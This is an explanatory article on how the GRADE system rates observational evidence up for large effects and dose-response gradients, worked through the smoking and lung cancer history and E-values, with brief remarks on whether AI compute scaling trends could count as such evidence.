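# Rating evidence up for large effects and dose-response gradients, and whether AI scaling trends qualify

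## What does it mean to rate evidence up?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for judging how much to trust a body of evidence about the health effects of a treatment or exposure. A working group of health researchers began developing it in 2000. Over 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook that the review network Cochrane publishes for its authors. Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from studies that did not assign the treatment at random starts at low. Reviewers may then raise the rating, or "rate up" the evidence, if the effect is large, if it varies with the dose (a dose-response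 gradient), or if the biases that remain in the studies work against the finding.

These rules raise two questions about artificial intelligence. The measured abilities of AI models have risen fairly smoothly as developers have used more computation. Does that rise increase certainty as a dose-response gradient does in medicine? And when a single AI system does something striking, does that count as a large effect?

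Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. A scaling trend is a rise in measured capability across released models with more training compute or later release dates, whereas a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to controlled training runs. A demonstration is one or a few observed cases in which an AI system did something notable, with no reported comparison group. GRADE's rules were written for health care, so the answers to both questions depend on what the rules do there and why.

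### The four levels

The wording of the levels below follows the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), which a newer GRADE Book has been gradually replacing since 2024. Older GRADE documents use the term "quality" of evidence where newer ones use "certainty."

| Rating | What the reviewer believes | Evidence that starts here |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | Randomised trials |
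| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but may differ substantially | None |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate | Observational studies |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate | None |

A rating covers one outcome across all the studies that measured it. Suppose several trials record both strokes and deaths, and the doctors know which treatment each patient received. Their expectations can influence whether they diagnose a stroke but hardly affect whether they record a death, so the evidence from these trials may be rated lower for stroke than for death.

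The levels divide a continuum, and the Handbook acknowledges that the divisions are somewhat arbitrary. It gives the example of evidence with several small doubts, none serious enough alone to lower the rating by a level. One reviewer might leave the rating at high and another might lower it to moderate, and both would have applied the system properly. Because reviewers may disagree, the Handbook requires them to state their judgments so that others can dispute them.

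### Why observational evidence starts low

A relative risk is the risk of an outcome in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. If 15 in 100 treated patients and 20 in 100 untreated patients have a heart attack, the relative risk is 0.75. Epidemiologists like the measure because it tends to vary less between populations than the absolute difference does. The same relative risk would lower an 80% risk to 60%.

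A confounder is a factor that is associated with the exposure and also affects the outcome, so it can make a harmless exposure look harmful. Several case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not, found more pancreatic cancer among coffee drinkers. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on a simplified version of GRADE, attributes this association to smoking. Smoking causes pancreatic cancer, and smokers drank more coffee.

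For example, suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 2,000 of 10,000 people who don't drink coffee. Suppose also that coffee has no effect on the cancer, which occurs in 30 of every 10,000 smokers and 10 of every 10,000 non-smokers. The coffee drinkers then have 18 cases among their smokers and 4 among their non-smokers, or 22 in all. The people who don't drink coffee have 6 and 8, or 14 in all. The relative risk for coffee is 22 divided by 14, or about 1.6, and all of the excess comes from smoking.

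An investigator who knows who smokes can correct this by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers. Within each comparison the relative risk is exactly 1. But suppose half of the smokers in each group say they do not smoke. Among the self-declared non-smokers there are now 13 cases in 7,000 coffee drinkers and 11 in 9,000 abstainers, a relative risk of about 1.5. Combining this result with the one for admitted smokers by the usual (Mantel-Haenszel) method still gives an adjusted relative risk of about 1.35, even though coffee has no effect on the risk. Confounding that remains after statistical adjustment is called residual confounding. Real studies also have confounders that nobody thought to measure, and the data don't show how many there are.

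Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin decides who drinks coffee, each group will have about the same share of smokers, even if nobody asks about smoking. The same holds for undiscovered causes of cancer, so reviewers start randomised trials at high. Observational studies, which GRADE papers also call non-randomised studies, are those in which the investigator did not assign the exposure. They start at low because, as Guyatt and colleagues argue, residual confounding is possible in all of them.

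Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a tool for directly assessing the bias that comes from lack of randomisation, may start observational studies at high instead of low. In the Cochrane chapter, Schünemann and colleagues expect these reviewers generally to take off two levels for confounding and for the way participants came to be in each group, which returns the evidence to low. They know of very few cases where taking off less was appropriate.

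Studies that follow only treated patients also start at low, and reviewers almost always move them down to very low. Of the designs GRADE covers, this one comes closest to an AI demonstration.

From either starting point, reviewers rate evidence down by one level for a serious problem, and in most cases by two for a very serious one. There are five such problems:

- Risk of bias: the investigators designed or ran the studies in ways that could distort the result, for instance by losing track of many patients.
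- Inconsistency: the studies give widely different results and nobody can explain the differences.
- Indirectness: the studies examined other people, treatments or outcomes than the ones in question.
- Imprecision: there were too few participants or events, so the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is wide.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed out of print.

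### What the reasons for rating up have in common

Observational evidence starts at low certainty because a hidden cause might explain the result. A large effect, a dose-response gradient and bias that works against the observed effect each make that explanation less plausible.

Reviewers usually count an effect as large when the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and as very large when it is above 5 or below 0.2. A confounder can produce such a figure on its own only if it is strong and very unevenly spread between the groups. Smoking triples the risk in the example. For smoking alone to give coffee a false relative risk of 2, half of the coffee drinkers would have to smoke even if none of the non-drinkers did. If a quarter of the non-drinkers smoked, every coffee drinker would have to. No distribution of smokers could push the figure above 3, so an investigator who found a relative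 risk of 6 for coffee could rule out smoking as the whole explanation without asking anyone whether they smoked, provided that smoking no more than triples the risk.

A hidden cause can explain a dose-response gradient only if it increases with the exposure. If cancer rises with each additional daily cup of coffee, smoking can explain the pattern only if people who drink more coffee also smoke more. Often that would be an unlikely coincidence, but in the real coffee studies, people who smoked more did drink more coffee. Reviewers therefore have to check whether a gradient is credible before they rate up for it.

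Whether a bias is opposing depends on the direction of the error. If the coffee drinkers had smoked less than the abstainers and still developed more cancer, the failure to measure smoking would have made coffee look safer than it was, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. The same argument applies to findings of no effect. If every plausible bias would have created a false association but the study found no association, a reviewer has more reason to believe that none exists.

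Under the Handbook, reviewers can rate evidence up one or two levels for a large effect, and one level for a dose-response gradient or opposing bias. In Core GRADE, Guyatt and colleagues keep only large effects and gradients as reasons for rating up. Reviewers still consider the direction of bias, but earlier, when deciding whether to rate down. If they judge that a flaw would have shrunk the observed effect, they do not rate the evidence down for it.

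The reasons for rating up all concern bias, mostly confounding, so a relative risk of 6 in one population doesn't show that the effect holds in the population of interest. Similarly, a steep gradient in a surrogate measure such as bone density leaves the effect on fractures uncertain.

### How seldom reviewers should do it

GRADE's reasons for rating up were not meant for routine use. *GRADE guidelines* (2011), the ninth paper of a series in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, sets out the detailed rules. MAGICapp's *How to rate up the quality of evidence*, a help page for users of guideline-writing software, reprints part of that paper, in which the authors expect rating up to be infrequent. They add that a randomised trial could in theory be rated up, but that they had yet to find a compelling example.

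Such examples are scarce because a trial rated high cannot be rated any higher, and a trial that has been rated down usually has a problem, such as a wide confidence interval or an unsuitable outcome, that the size or gradient of the effect does little to resolve.

In the Handbook, Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to consider all five reasons for rating down before any reason for rating up, and to rate up only rarely if they have found serious limitations. Guyatt and colleagues are stricter about large effects in Core GRADE, where reviewers consider them only if the observational evidence has not already fallen from low to very low. The Cochrane chapter is a little more permissive, allowing that in unusual circumstances reviewers might rate up even randomised trials that they have rated down.

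The stricter rule makes sense because a flaw in a study can produce the large effect that reviewers would then use to rate the evidence up. The Handbook's editors warn about subjective outcomes for this reason. Assessors who are scoring something like pain, and who know which patients received a new treatment, may report a large improvement in large part because they hope to see one. If reviewers took off a level for the lack of blinding and then restored it for the size of the effect, they could be restoring it because of the bias that the lack of blinding caused.

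### The claim that a rating concerns

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines a certainty rating as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. The threshold may be no effect, or the smallest effect that patients would care about. So two reviewers can rate the same data differently, without either making a mistake, because they are rating different claims.

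The Handbook gives an example. Seven randomised trials compared angioplasty, in which doctors widen a narrowed carotid artery from inside, with endarterectomy, in which surgeons open the artery and clear it out. The carotid artery carries blood to the brain. After angioplasty 16 of 1,482 patients died, and after endarterectomy 19 of 1,465. The relative risk was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.66, which is compatible with both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm. In absolute terms the death rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.0. The editors reason that if one percentage point is the smallest difference that matters to patients, the trials have excluded a difference that matters and reviewers need not rate down for imprecision. If a smaller difference matters, reviewers should rate down on the same data.

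Claims about compute divide in a similar way. One is that released models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests. A much larger claim is that compute itself, apart from the better methods and data that came with it, produced at least half of the improvement. The same test scores support this claim less well. A third claim, that the next tenfold increase in compute will bring an equal gain, is a forecast about models nobody has built, so a reviewer would have to treat all existing evidence for it as indirect.

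## Why did the evidence on smoking and lung cancer convince without a randomised trial?

The association between coffee and pancreatic cancer came from smoking. In the 1950s some scientists suspected that the association between smoking and lung cancer also came from something else. A trial could have settled the question, but it would have required people to smoke for decades, so researchers had to rely on observational evidence, which eventually persuaded almost everyone.

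Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others suspected tobacco, or air pollution from car exhausts, tarred roads and coal fires.

### Doll and Hill's hospital patients

In the best-known early study, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who had diseases other than cancer. For each lung cancer patient, an interviewer looked for a cancer-free patient of the same sex and five-year age group, usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

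Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group. The table divides the men by how much they last smoked regularly before falling ill, with pipe tobacco converted to cigarettes. If smoking were unrelated to lung cancer, the last column would be close to 1 in every row.

| Cigarettes a day | Men with lung cancer | Men with other diseases | Ratio |
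|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 0.07 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 0.60 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 0.85 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 1.03 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 1.92 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 2.46 |

A case-control study cannot measure risk directly, because the investigators decide how many people with and without the disease to include. It can give an odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare. Here the odds ratio is the number of smokers per non-smoker among the lung cancer patients (647/2) divided by the same figure for the other patients (622/27), or about 14. If four of the men with lung cancer had been non-smokers instead of two, it would have been about 7. The increase in the odds ratio from light to heavy smokers is based on far more people, so a few patients would change it less.

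Doll and Hill also checked whether interviewer bias could explain the pattern. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about smoking. Of these patients, 209 turned out not to have the disease. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, they would have recorded these 209 as heavy smokers. Instead, their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

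One result that didn't fit was that 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers in the comparison group. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill used all the other patients they had interviewed as the comparison group and allowed for age and sex, but there was still no sign that inhaling raised the risk. They accepted the finding without explaining it.

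Doll and Hill also roughly estimated the relative risk at each level of smoking, by assuming that their London comparison patients smoked as much as other Londoners. The estimated risk was 6 times that of non-smokers for people smoking about 3 cigarettes a day, 26 times for 20 a day and 65 times for 60 a day. They called the assumptions speculative, and the study they began next gave lower figures.

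### The British doctors

In 1951 Doll and Hill sent doctors in the United Kingdom a questionnaire about smoking, then tracked who died and of what. The doctors described their habits before any later diagnosis could bias their answers. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reported the results after 50 years. Two thirds of the male doctors, 34,439 men, had replied. By 2001, 25,346 of them had died, 1,052 from lung cancer.

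The rates below are adjusted for age and calendar year. Current cigarette smokers are men who reported smoking only cigarettes in every reply. Each relative risk is a group's rate divided by the rate for lifelong non-smokers.

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smoker | 0.17 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smoker | 0.68 | 4.0 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 1.31 | 7.7 |
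| 15–24 a day | 2.33 | 13.7 |
| 25 or more a day | 4.17 | 24.5 |

The lung cancer death rate for all current cigarette smokers was 2.49, and men who had quit died of the disease at a little over a quarter of that rate. The true benefit of quitting may be larger because, as Doll and colleagues point out, some people quit because they are already ill, and their deaths are then counted among former smokers.

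### Fisher's inherited constitution

Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of the theory of randomised experiments, didn't think any of this proved causation. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he began with the three ways an association between A and B can arise: A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. Random assignment would rule out the last two, but nobody had assigned smoking at random. He had read that nineteen investigations agreed with Doll and Hill, but he dismissed them as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind." This objection is fair, because a confounder that affects one study of smokers probably affects the next one too.

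Fisher thought that the most likely common cause was people's genes. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer and in which cancers they get, so he expected people with different genes to differ as well. He also guessed that genes influence whether people smoke and whether they choose a pipe or cigarettes. If the genes that inclined people to cigarettes also inclined them to lung cancer, smokers would get more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. He also raised the possibility that cancer causes smoking, reasoning that slight chronic inflammation is present for years before a lung cancer appears and that people might smoke for comfort.

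Fisher did not claim to have proved either idea. He asked for research on inhaling and on genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers, and he complained that Doll and Hill had left inhaling out of the questionnaire for doctors. He also pointed out that lung cancer had risen faster in men than in women, although smoking had increased much more in women.

The idea that cancer causes smoking is the weakest of these objections. Doll and Hill found that their patients had started smoking before any symptoms, typically 20 to 50 years before the disease, while Fisher estimated that lung cancer took about fifteen years to develop.

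The objection about women was a better one in 1958, but it didn't last. Doll and Hill had already noted that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started. *Smoking cessation*, an article in The Scientist, describes a later British study by Richard Peto and colleagues. Between 1950 and 1990, the estimated risk of dying from lung cancer by age 75 rose from 1% to 10% among women who smoked and from 6% to 16% among men who smoked. By 1990 many more smokers had been smoking since their youth. A population's genes barely change in 40 years, so Fisher's theory can't easily explain these increases unless the kind of person who smoked had changed a great deal.

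### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered Fisher in *Smoking and lung cancer* by working out what properties any factor such as his proposed gene would need to produce the whole association. They did not have to find the gene or prove that it did not exist.

Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and that a hidden factor, which people either have or lack, multiplies the risk by R. Let b be the risk for people without the factor. A proportion p1 of smokers and a smaller proportion p0 of non-smokers have it. The average risk among smokers is then

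b(1 − p1) + bRp1 = b(1 + p1(R − 1)).

The same expression with p0 in place of p1 gives the average risk among non-smokers. Dividing one by the other cancels b, and the relative risk that an investigator would observe is

RR = (1 + p1(R − 1)) / (1 + p0(R − 1)).

This relative risk is always smaller than p1/p0, because subtracting it from p1/p0 leaves

(p1 − p0) / (p0(1 + p0(R − 1))),

which is positive whenever the factor is more common among smokers. RR gets close to p1/p0 only as R becomes extremely large. RR also cannot exceed R, since the top of the fraction is at most R and the bottom is at least 1. So a hidden factor can explain the whole association only if it is at least RR times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and also multiplies the risk of cancer at least RR times.

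Cornfield and colleagues took smokers' relative risk of lung cancer to be about 9. For a hidden factor to explain all of that, fewer than one in nine non-smokers could have it, even if every smoker did. If half of smokers had it, the limit for non-smokers would be one in eighteen, assuming the factor's effect on cancer was unlimited. If it multiplied cancer risk by a more ordinary 20, the limit would fall to 0.9%, making the factor 57 times as common among smokers.

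The requirement is harder to meet for heavy smokers. British doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had a relative risk of 24.5. If all of them had the factor, no more than about 4% of non-smokers could have it, and it would have to raise the risk of lung cancer at least 24.5 times.

The gradient adds a further constraint, because a single factor has to fit the death rates at every level of smoking. If the factor multiplied the risk by 50 and 1% of non-smokers had it, then to reproduce the doctors' death rates it would have to be present in about 21% of men smoking 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 40% of those smoking 15 to 24 and 73% of those smoking 25 or more, but only 10% of former smokers. Fisher could still have replied that the genes that make people smoke heavily also make it hard to quit. But he would have needed a gene that tracked people's daily consumption very closely and had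 a very large effect on one disease.

The algebra does not rule out such a factor. To do that, Cornfield and colleagues relied on a factual judgment, which *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes, that "no such agent has been found or suggested." Their condition covers only factors that people either have or lack, but later statisticians extended it to other kinds. Those extensions led to the E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the exposure and the disease, assuming the two links are equally strong, to fully explain the association between them.

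Fisher was partly right that genes could affect both smoking and lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) describes how VanderWeele and colleagues found variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking behaviour and also affect lung cancer directly. At a given level of smoking, people with two copies of the variant had 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of people with none (confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2). By itself, a factor that strong cannot create a relative risk above about 1.7, however unevenly it is spread between smokers and non-smokers. Even if every doctor who smoked had carried two copies and no non-smoker had carried any, smoking would still have had to account for a relative risk of between 8 and 9.

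### Other populations and other kinds of evidence

A calculation about confounding can't rule out that the association comes from a mistake in one study or from something peculiar to London hospitals or British doctors. By the time of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, there was much more evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how the reports reasoned about causes, gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 (95% confidence interval 4.82 to 6.11) for the 25 case-control studies, though individual studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. It also reports that in seven cohort studies, which followed smokers and non-smokers forward in time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, with a range from 4.9 to 20.2.

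The committee set aside two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no excess deaths among tobacco workers. The studies compared these workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and lacked records of which workers smoked.

Fisher's complaint about repetition applies less to this collection than to the nineteen studies he had in mind, because case-control and cohort studies have different weaknesses. Patients might misremember their smoking after a diagnosis, a problem the cohort study of doctors avoided by asking about smoking beforehand. A cohort study might lose track of people, which can't happen in a hospital study because it doesn't follow anyone. Confounding could still affect both designs, so Cornfield's argument was also needed.

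Evidence about mechanism came more slowly. In 1950 the only carcinogen that chemists had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and Doll and Hill wondered whether it came from insecticides sprayed on the crop. Cornfield and colleagues could draw on experimental findings as well as studies of patients. The International Agency for Research on Cancer recognised tobacco smoke as a carcinogen in 1986, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. Many people were convinced long before that, so they evidently didn't need a full account of the mechanism.

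### Hill on strength and gradient

Fisher reported that Hill had at first been unwilling to claim that causation was proved. In a 1965 lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?*, Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal: strength, consistency across studies, specificity, whether the exposure came first, dose-response gradient, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy.

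Hill put strength of association first on his list and used smoking to explain why. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most about twice that of non-smokers, and some other difference in how smokers live might explain the excess. The excess for lung cancer was so large that, as in Cornfield's condition, any other explanation would have to be tied very closely to smoking and to the amount smoked, so researchers should have been able to detect it.

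Hill warned against ruling out a cause just because an association is weak, since many people may be exposed to a cause and only a few of them affected. Most people who carry the meningococcus, for example, never develop meningitis.

Hill thought that the steady rise in lung cancer with daily cigarettes added a great deal to the comparison of smokers with non-smokers, because it had a simple explanation. If light smokers had died at a higher rate than heavy ones, the case for causation would have been weaker, though not necessarily destroyed, and would have needed a more complicated explanation. He acknowledged that exposure is often hard to measure well enough to look for a gradient.

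Hill set no minimum number of the nine considerations that the evidence had to meet. He said that none of them could prove or disprove causation and that none was indispensable. He also thought that the evidence needed before acting depends on how much the action burdens people, and that making people give up cigarettes they enjoy calls for very strong evidence.

### The evidence under today's GRADE rules

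The evidence in people that smoking cigarettes raises the risk of dying from lung cancer is all observational, so its certainty rating starts at low.

*Health effects associated with smoking* (Dai, Gil and colleagues, 2022), the most recent large synthesis, combined 25 cohort and 53 case-control studies. It measured exposure in pack-years, where one pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year.

| Pack-years | Relative risk of lung cancer | 95% uncertainty interval |
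|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.19–2.15 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 1.40–4.53 |
| 20 | 5.11 | 1.84–14.99 |
| 40 | 11.62 | 2.49–58.73 |
| 51 | 13.42 | 2.63–74.59 |

The intervals are wide because Dai and colleagues build the disagreement between studies into them. Their Burden of Proof method also produces a cautious curve, which estimates the smallest harm consistent with the evidence. Even on that curve, the average increase in risk across the typical range of smoking is 107%.

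A reviewer would next consider the reasons for rating down:

- **Risk of bias.** The 1950 interviewers knew the diagnoses, but Doll and Hill tested for the resulting bias and found none. The study of doctors recorded smoking in advance and lost track of very few men. Confounding remains possible, but the low starting point already accounts for it.
- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree widely about the size of the effect but hardly at all about its direction. A reviewer should not rate down for this when the claim is only that smoking raises the risk. The claim that it raises the risk at least tenfold would be a different matter.
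- **Indirectness.** The studies examined the exposure, the disease and the kinds of people that the claim is about.
- **Imprecision.** Even the widest intervals in the table exclude no effect.
- **Publication bias.** Dai and colleagues detected signs of it, even after removing the 10% of results that fitted worst.

The difficult decision is whether to rate down for publication bias. Doing so would put the evidence at very low, and the stricter rule in Core GRADE would then prevent any rating up for a large effect. One of the best-supported findings in medicine would stay at very low certainty. Publication bias should not be ignored, but it mainly affects the size of the pooled estimate. All seven cohorts in the 1964 report found at least a 4.9-fold difference, and unpublished studies would have to be both numerous and very large to cancel that out. Leaving the rating at low is therefore the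 better judgment.

The relative risk of lung cancer is above 5 at 20 pack-years, and it was between 7.7 and 24.5 for the doctors who smoked. Effects this large can then raise the evidence rating from low to high, so the dose-response gradient can't raise it any further. The gradient alone would raise it only to moderate.

The gradient matters more for light smoking. At 10 pack-years the relative risk is 2.48, which is large but not very large. That raises the rating one level, to moderate, and the gradient is needed to raise it to high. At 5 pack-years the relative risk is 1.58, which doesn't count as large, so only the gradient can raise the rating. The rating is then moderate, provided that the gradient is credible.

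GRADE does not rate evidence up for several things that helped to convince people at the time. Agreement between studies only keeps the evidence from being rated down. The fall in risk after quitting and the animal experiments are not among the reasons for rating up, although both made Fisher's explanation harder to believe.

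## How large must an effect be to raise certainty?

A large effect (a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5) can raise the certainty of observational evidence by one level, and a very large effect (above 5 or below 0.2) can raise it by two. Guyatt and colleagues use similar thresholds for odds ratios and for hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups.

Core GRADE does not allow rating up evidence that serious flaws have already moved down to very low. It also requires an estimate precise enough to rule out effects smaller than the threshold. A relative risk of 3 with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.4 would not qualify, since the true figure could well be below 2. The case for rating up is stronger when a treatment works quickly, as adrenaline does in anaphylaxis, or when patients would otherwise get steadily worse.

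Guyatt and colleagues illustrate the rule with sudden infant death syndrome. A systematic review of observational studies compared babies who slept on their fronts with babies who slept on their backs and found an odds ratio of 4.46, with a confidence interval from 2.98 to 6.68. The whole interval lies above 2, so reviewers can rate the evidence up one level, from low to moderate, but not two, because the estimate is below 5.

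The evidence for the same comparison was weaker in 1970. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) gives a pooled odds ratio of 2.93 for the studies available by then, but the lower limit of the confidence interval was only 1.15, so a reviewer following today's rules could not have rated the evidence up for size. Parents still heard until the early 1990s that they should lay babies on their fronts. Low certainty was a poor reason to keep giving that advice, since the evidence already pointed towards harm and turning a baby over takes almost no effort.

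The precision condition would also limit how far some smoking estimates could raise the rating. At 20 pack-years, Dai and colleagues' estimate for lung cancer is above 5, but its interval starts at 1.84, so a strict reviewer could not raise the rating for size at all. At 40 pack-years, the interval starts at 2.49, which justifies raising it one level. The seven cohort studies in the 1964 Surgeon General's report would better support raising it two levels, because their combined relative risk was more than twice the threshold of 5.

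### Why the thresholds are 2 and 5

Guyatt and colleagues base the thresholds on modelling studies, which found that confounders are unlikely to explain a relative risk above 2 and very unlikely to explain one above 5. The table illustrates this with the formula behind Cornfield's condition. It gives the false relative risk that an investigator would find if an exposure did nothing but 60% of exposed people had some hidden factor that raised their risk.

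| The factor multiplies risk by | 40% of unexposed people have it | 20% have it | 6% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 2.29 | 4.16 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 2.58 | 5.79 |

A factor that is three times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed has to multiply the risk by 6 to produce a relative risk of 2, and it can never produce one of 5. Even a factor that is ten times as common has to multiply the risk by more than 14 to produce a relative risk of 5.

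Algebra can't show whether such factors exist, because that depends on the disease. Suppose that 90% of people who carry cigarette lighters smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 14. Carrying a lighter would then have a relative risk of about 5.5. A reviewer who looked only at the thresholds would raise the evidence that lighters cause lung cancer from low to high. The condition about flaws prevents this, because failing to adjust for smoking would be a serious flaw in a study of lighters. The condition offers less protection when nobody knows which factor a study should have adjusted for.

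### The E-value

The table requires a guess about how many people have the hidden factor. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value, which does without one. They describe a hidden cause by two numbers. Call C the number of times more common it is among exposed people than among unexposed people, and R the number of times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The most that it can inflate the relative risk is then

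B = (C × R) / (C + R − 1).

In the invented coffee example, smoking was three times as common among coffee drinkers and tripled the risk of cancer, so B is 9/5, or 1.8. This is larger than the false relative risk of about 1.6 because B describes the worst case, in which every coffee drinker smokes and a third of people who don't drink coffee do.

VanderWeele and Ding apply the formula to a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Babies who received only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as babies who received only breast milk (confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The investigators had adjusted for income, education and other factors, but not for whether the mother smoked. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4 and was twice as common among the mothers who used formula, B would be 8/5, or 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a relative risk of at least 2.4, so under these assumptions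 smoking can't explain the whole association.

Readers may suspect that an investigator chose the 4 and the 2 to make the result look sturdy. The E-value avoids this by making C and R equal. Writing E for their shared value and setting B equal to the observed relative risk gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR.

This rearranges to E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0. One solution is below 1 and has no meaning here. The other is the E-value:

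E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a relative risk of 2 the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. For a relative risk of 5 it is 5 + √20, or 9.47. The formula requires inverting relative risks below 1, so 0.5 and 0.2 give the same two values.

A hidden cause could therefore explain away a doubling of risk if it were 3.41 times as common among the exposed and also multiplied the risk by 3.41. If either number is smaller, the other must be larger. To explain away a relative risk of 5, a cause that is six times as common among the exposed would have to multiply the risk by 25. A cause that is only five times as common could not explain it away, however much it raised the risk, which is Cornfield's condition again.

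The formula also works with an odds ratio if fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome, according to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*. Sudden infant death is far rarer than that. The odds ratio of 4.46 for front sleeping has an E-value of 8.39, and the lower end of its interval, 2.98, has an E-value of 5.41. For confounding to explain this association, parents who lay babies on their fronts would have to differ from other parents in some very striking way.

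A result with a very low p-value can still have a small E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two other findings about breastfeeding. Breastfed children had a relative risk of leukaemia of 0.80 (p < 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the E-value is only 1.8, which means a fairly ordinary difference between families could account for the result. Women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer. Chance is a slightly more plausible explanation there (p = 0.006), but the E-value is 3.4, so confounding would have to be stronger to explain the result.

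### Objections to the E-value

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, object that the E-value is almost a straight-line function of the effect estimate and so adds no information to it. For large relative risks, the E-value is close to twice the relative risk. Ding concedes in his textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), that this is partly true, but he thinks the E-value is still easier to interpret. Under GRADE, a reviewer who finds a relative risk of 5 and then reports an E-value of 9.47 therefore has one piece of evidence for rating up, not two.

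Ioannidis and colleagues also worry that dozens of weak hidden causes could together exceed a large E-value. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, examined this with records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They asked whether patients who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. The records contained 14 possible confounders, which they treated as the complete set. This let them pretend that some of the 14 were hidden and compare the resulting bias with the strength of those confounders.

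The relative risk was 1.24 with all 14 confounders hidden and 1.15 with all 14 controlled, a bias of about 7%. The E-value for 1.24 is 1.79. But the combined strength of the 14 confounders was 9.93 for their association with the exposure and 261 for their association with the outcome. These figures are large because each compares extreme combinations of the 14 characteristics, such as patients with every risk factor and patients with none. Few patients are at the extremes, so the actual bias was small.

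Both worries about E-values are therefore justified. The joint strength of many weak confounders can far exceed a large E-value, so a large E-value is less reassuring than it looks. A small E-value need not be alarming, because confounders that exceed it many times over may still cause little bias.

In *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021) draw attention to an assumption about how common the hidden cause is. The bound B is exact only if every exposed person has it. A cause with both links at 3.41 can create a relative risk of 2 if all the exposed people have it, but only 1.63 if half of them do. The E-value leaves out how common a confounder is, but someone who roughly knows this should use that knowledge.

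Researchers do not seem to use E-values very critically. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 516 E-values in 87 papers, only 14 of which conceded that confounding threatened their conclusions. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that people misuse E-values but point out that without them, papers often would not address unmeasured confounding. Of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 did not discuss it.

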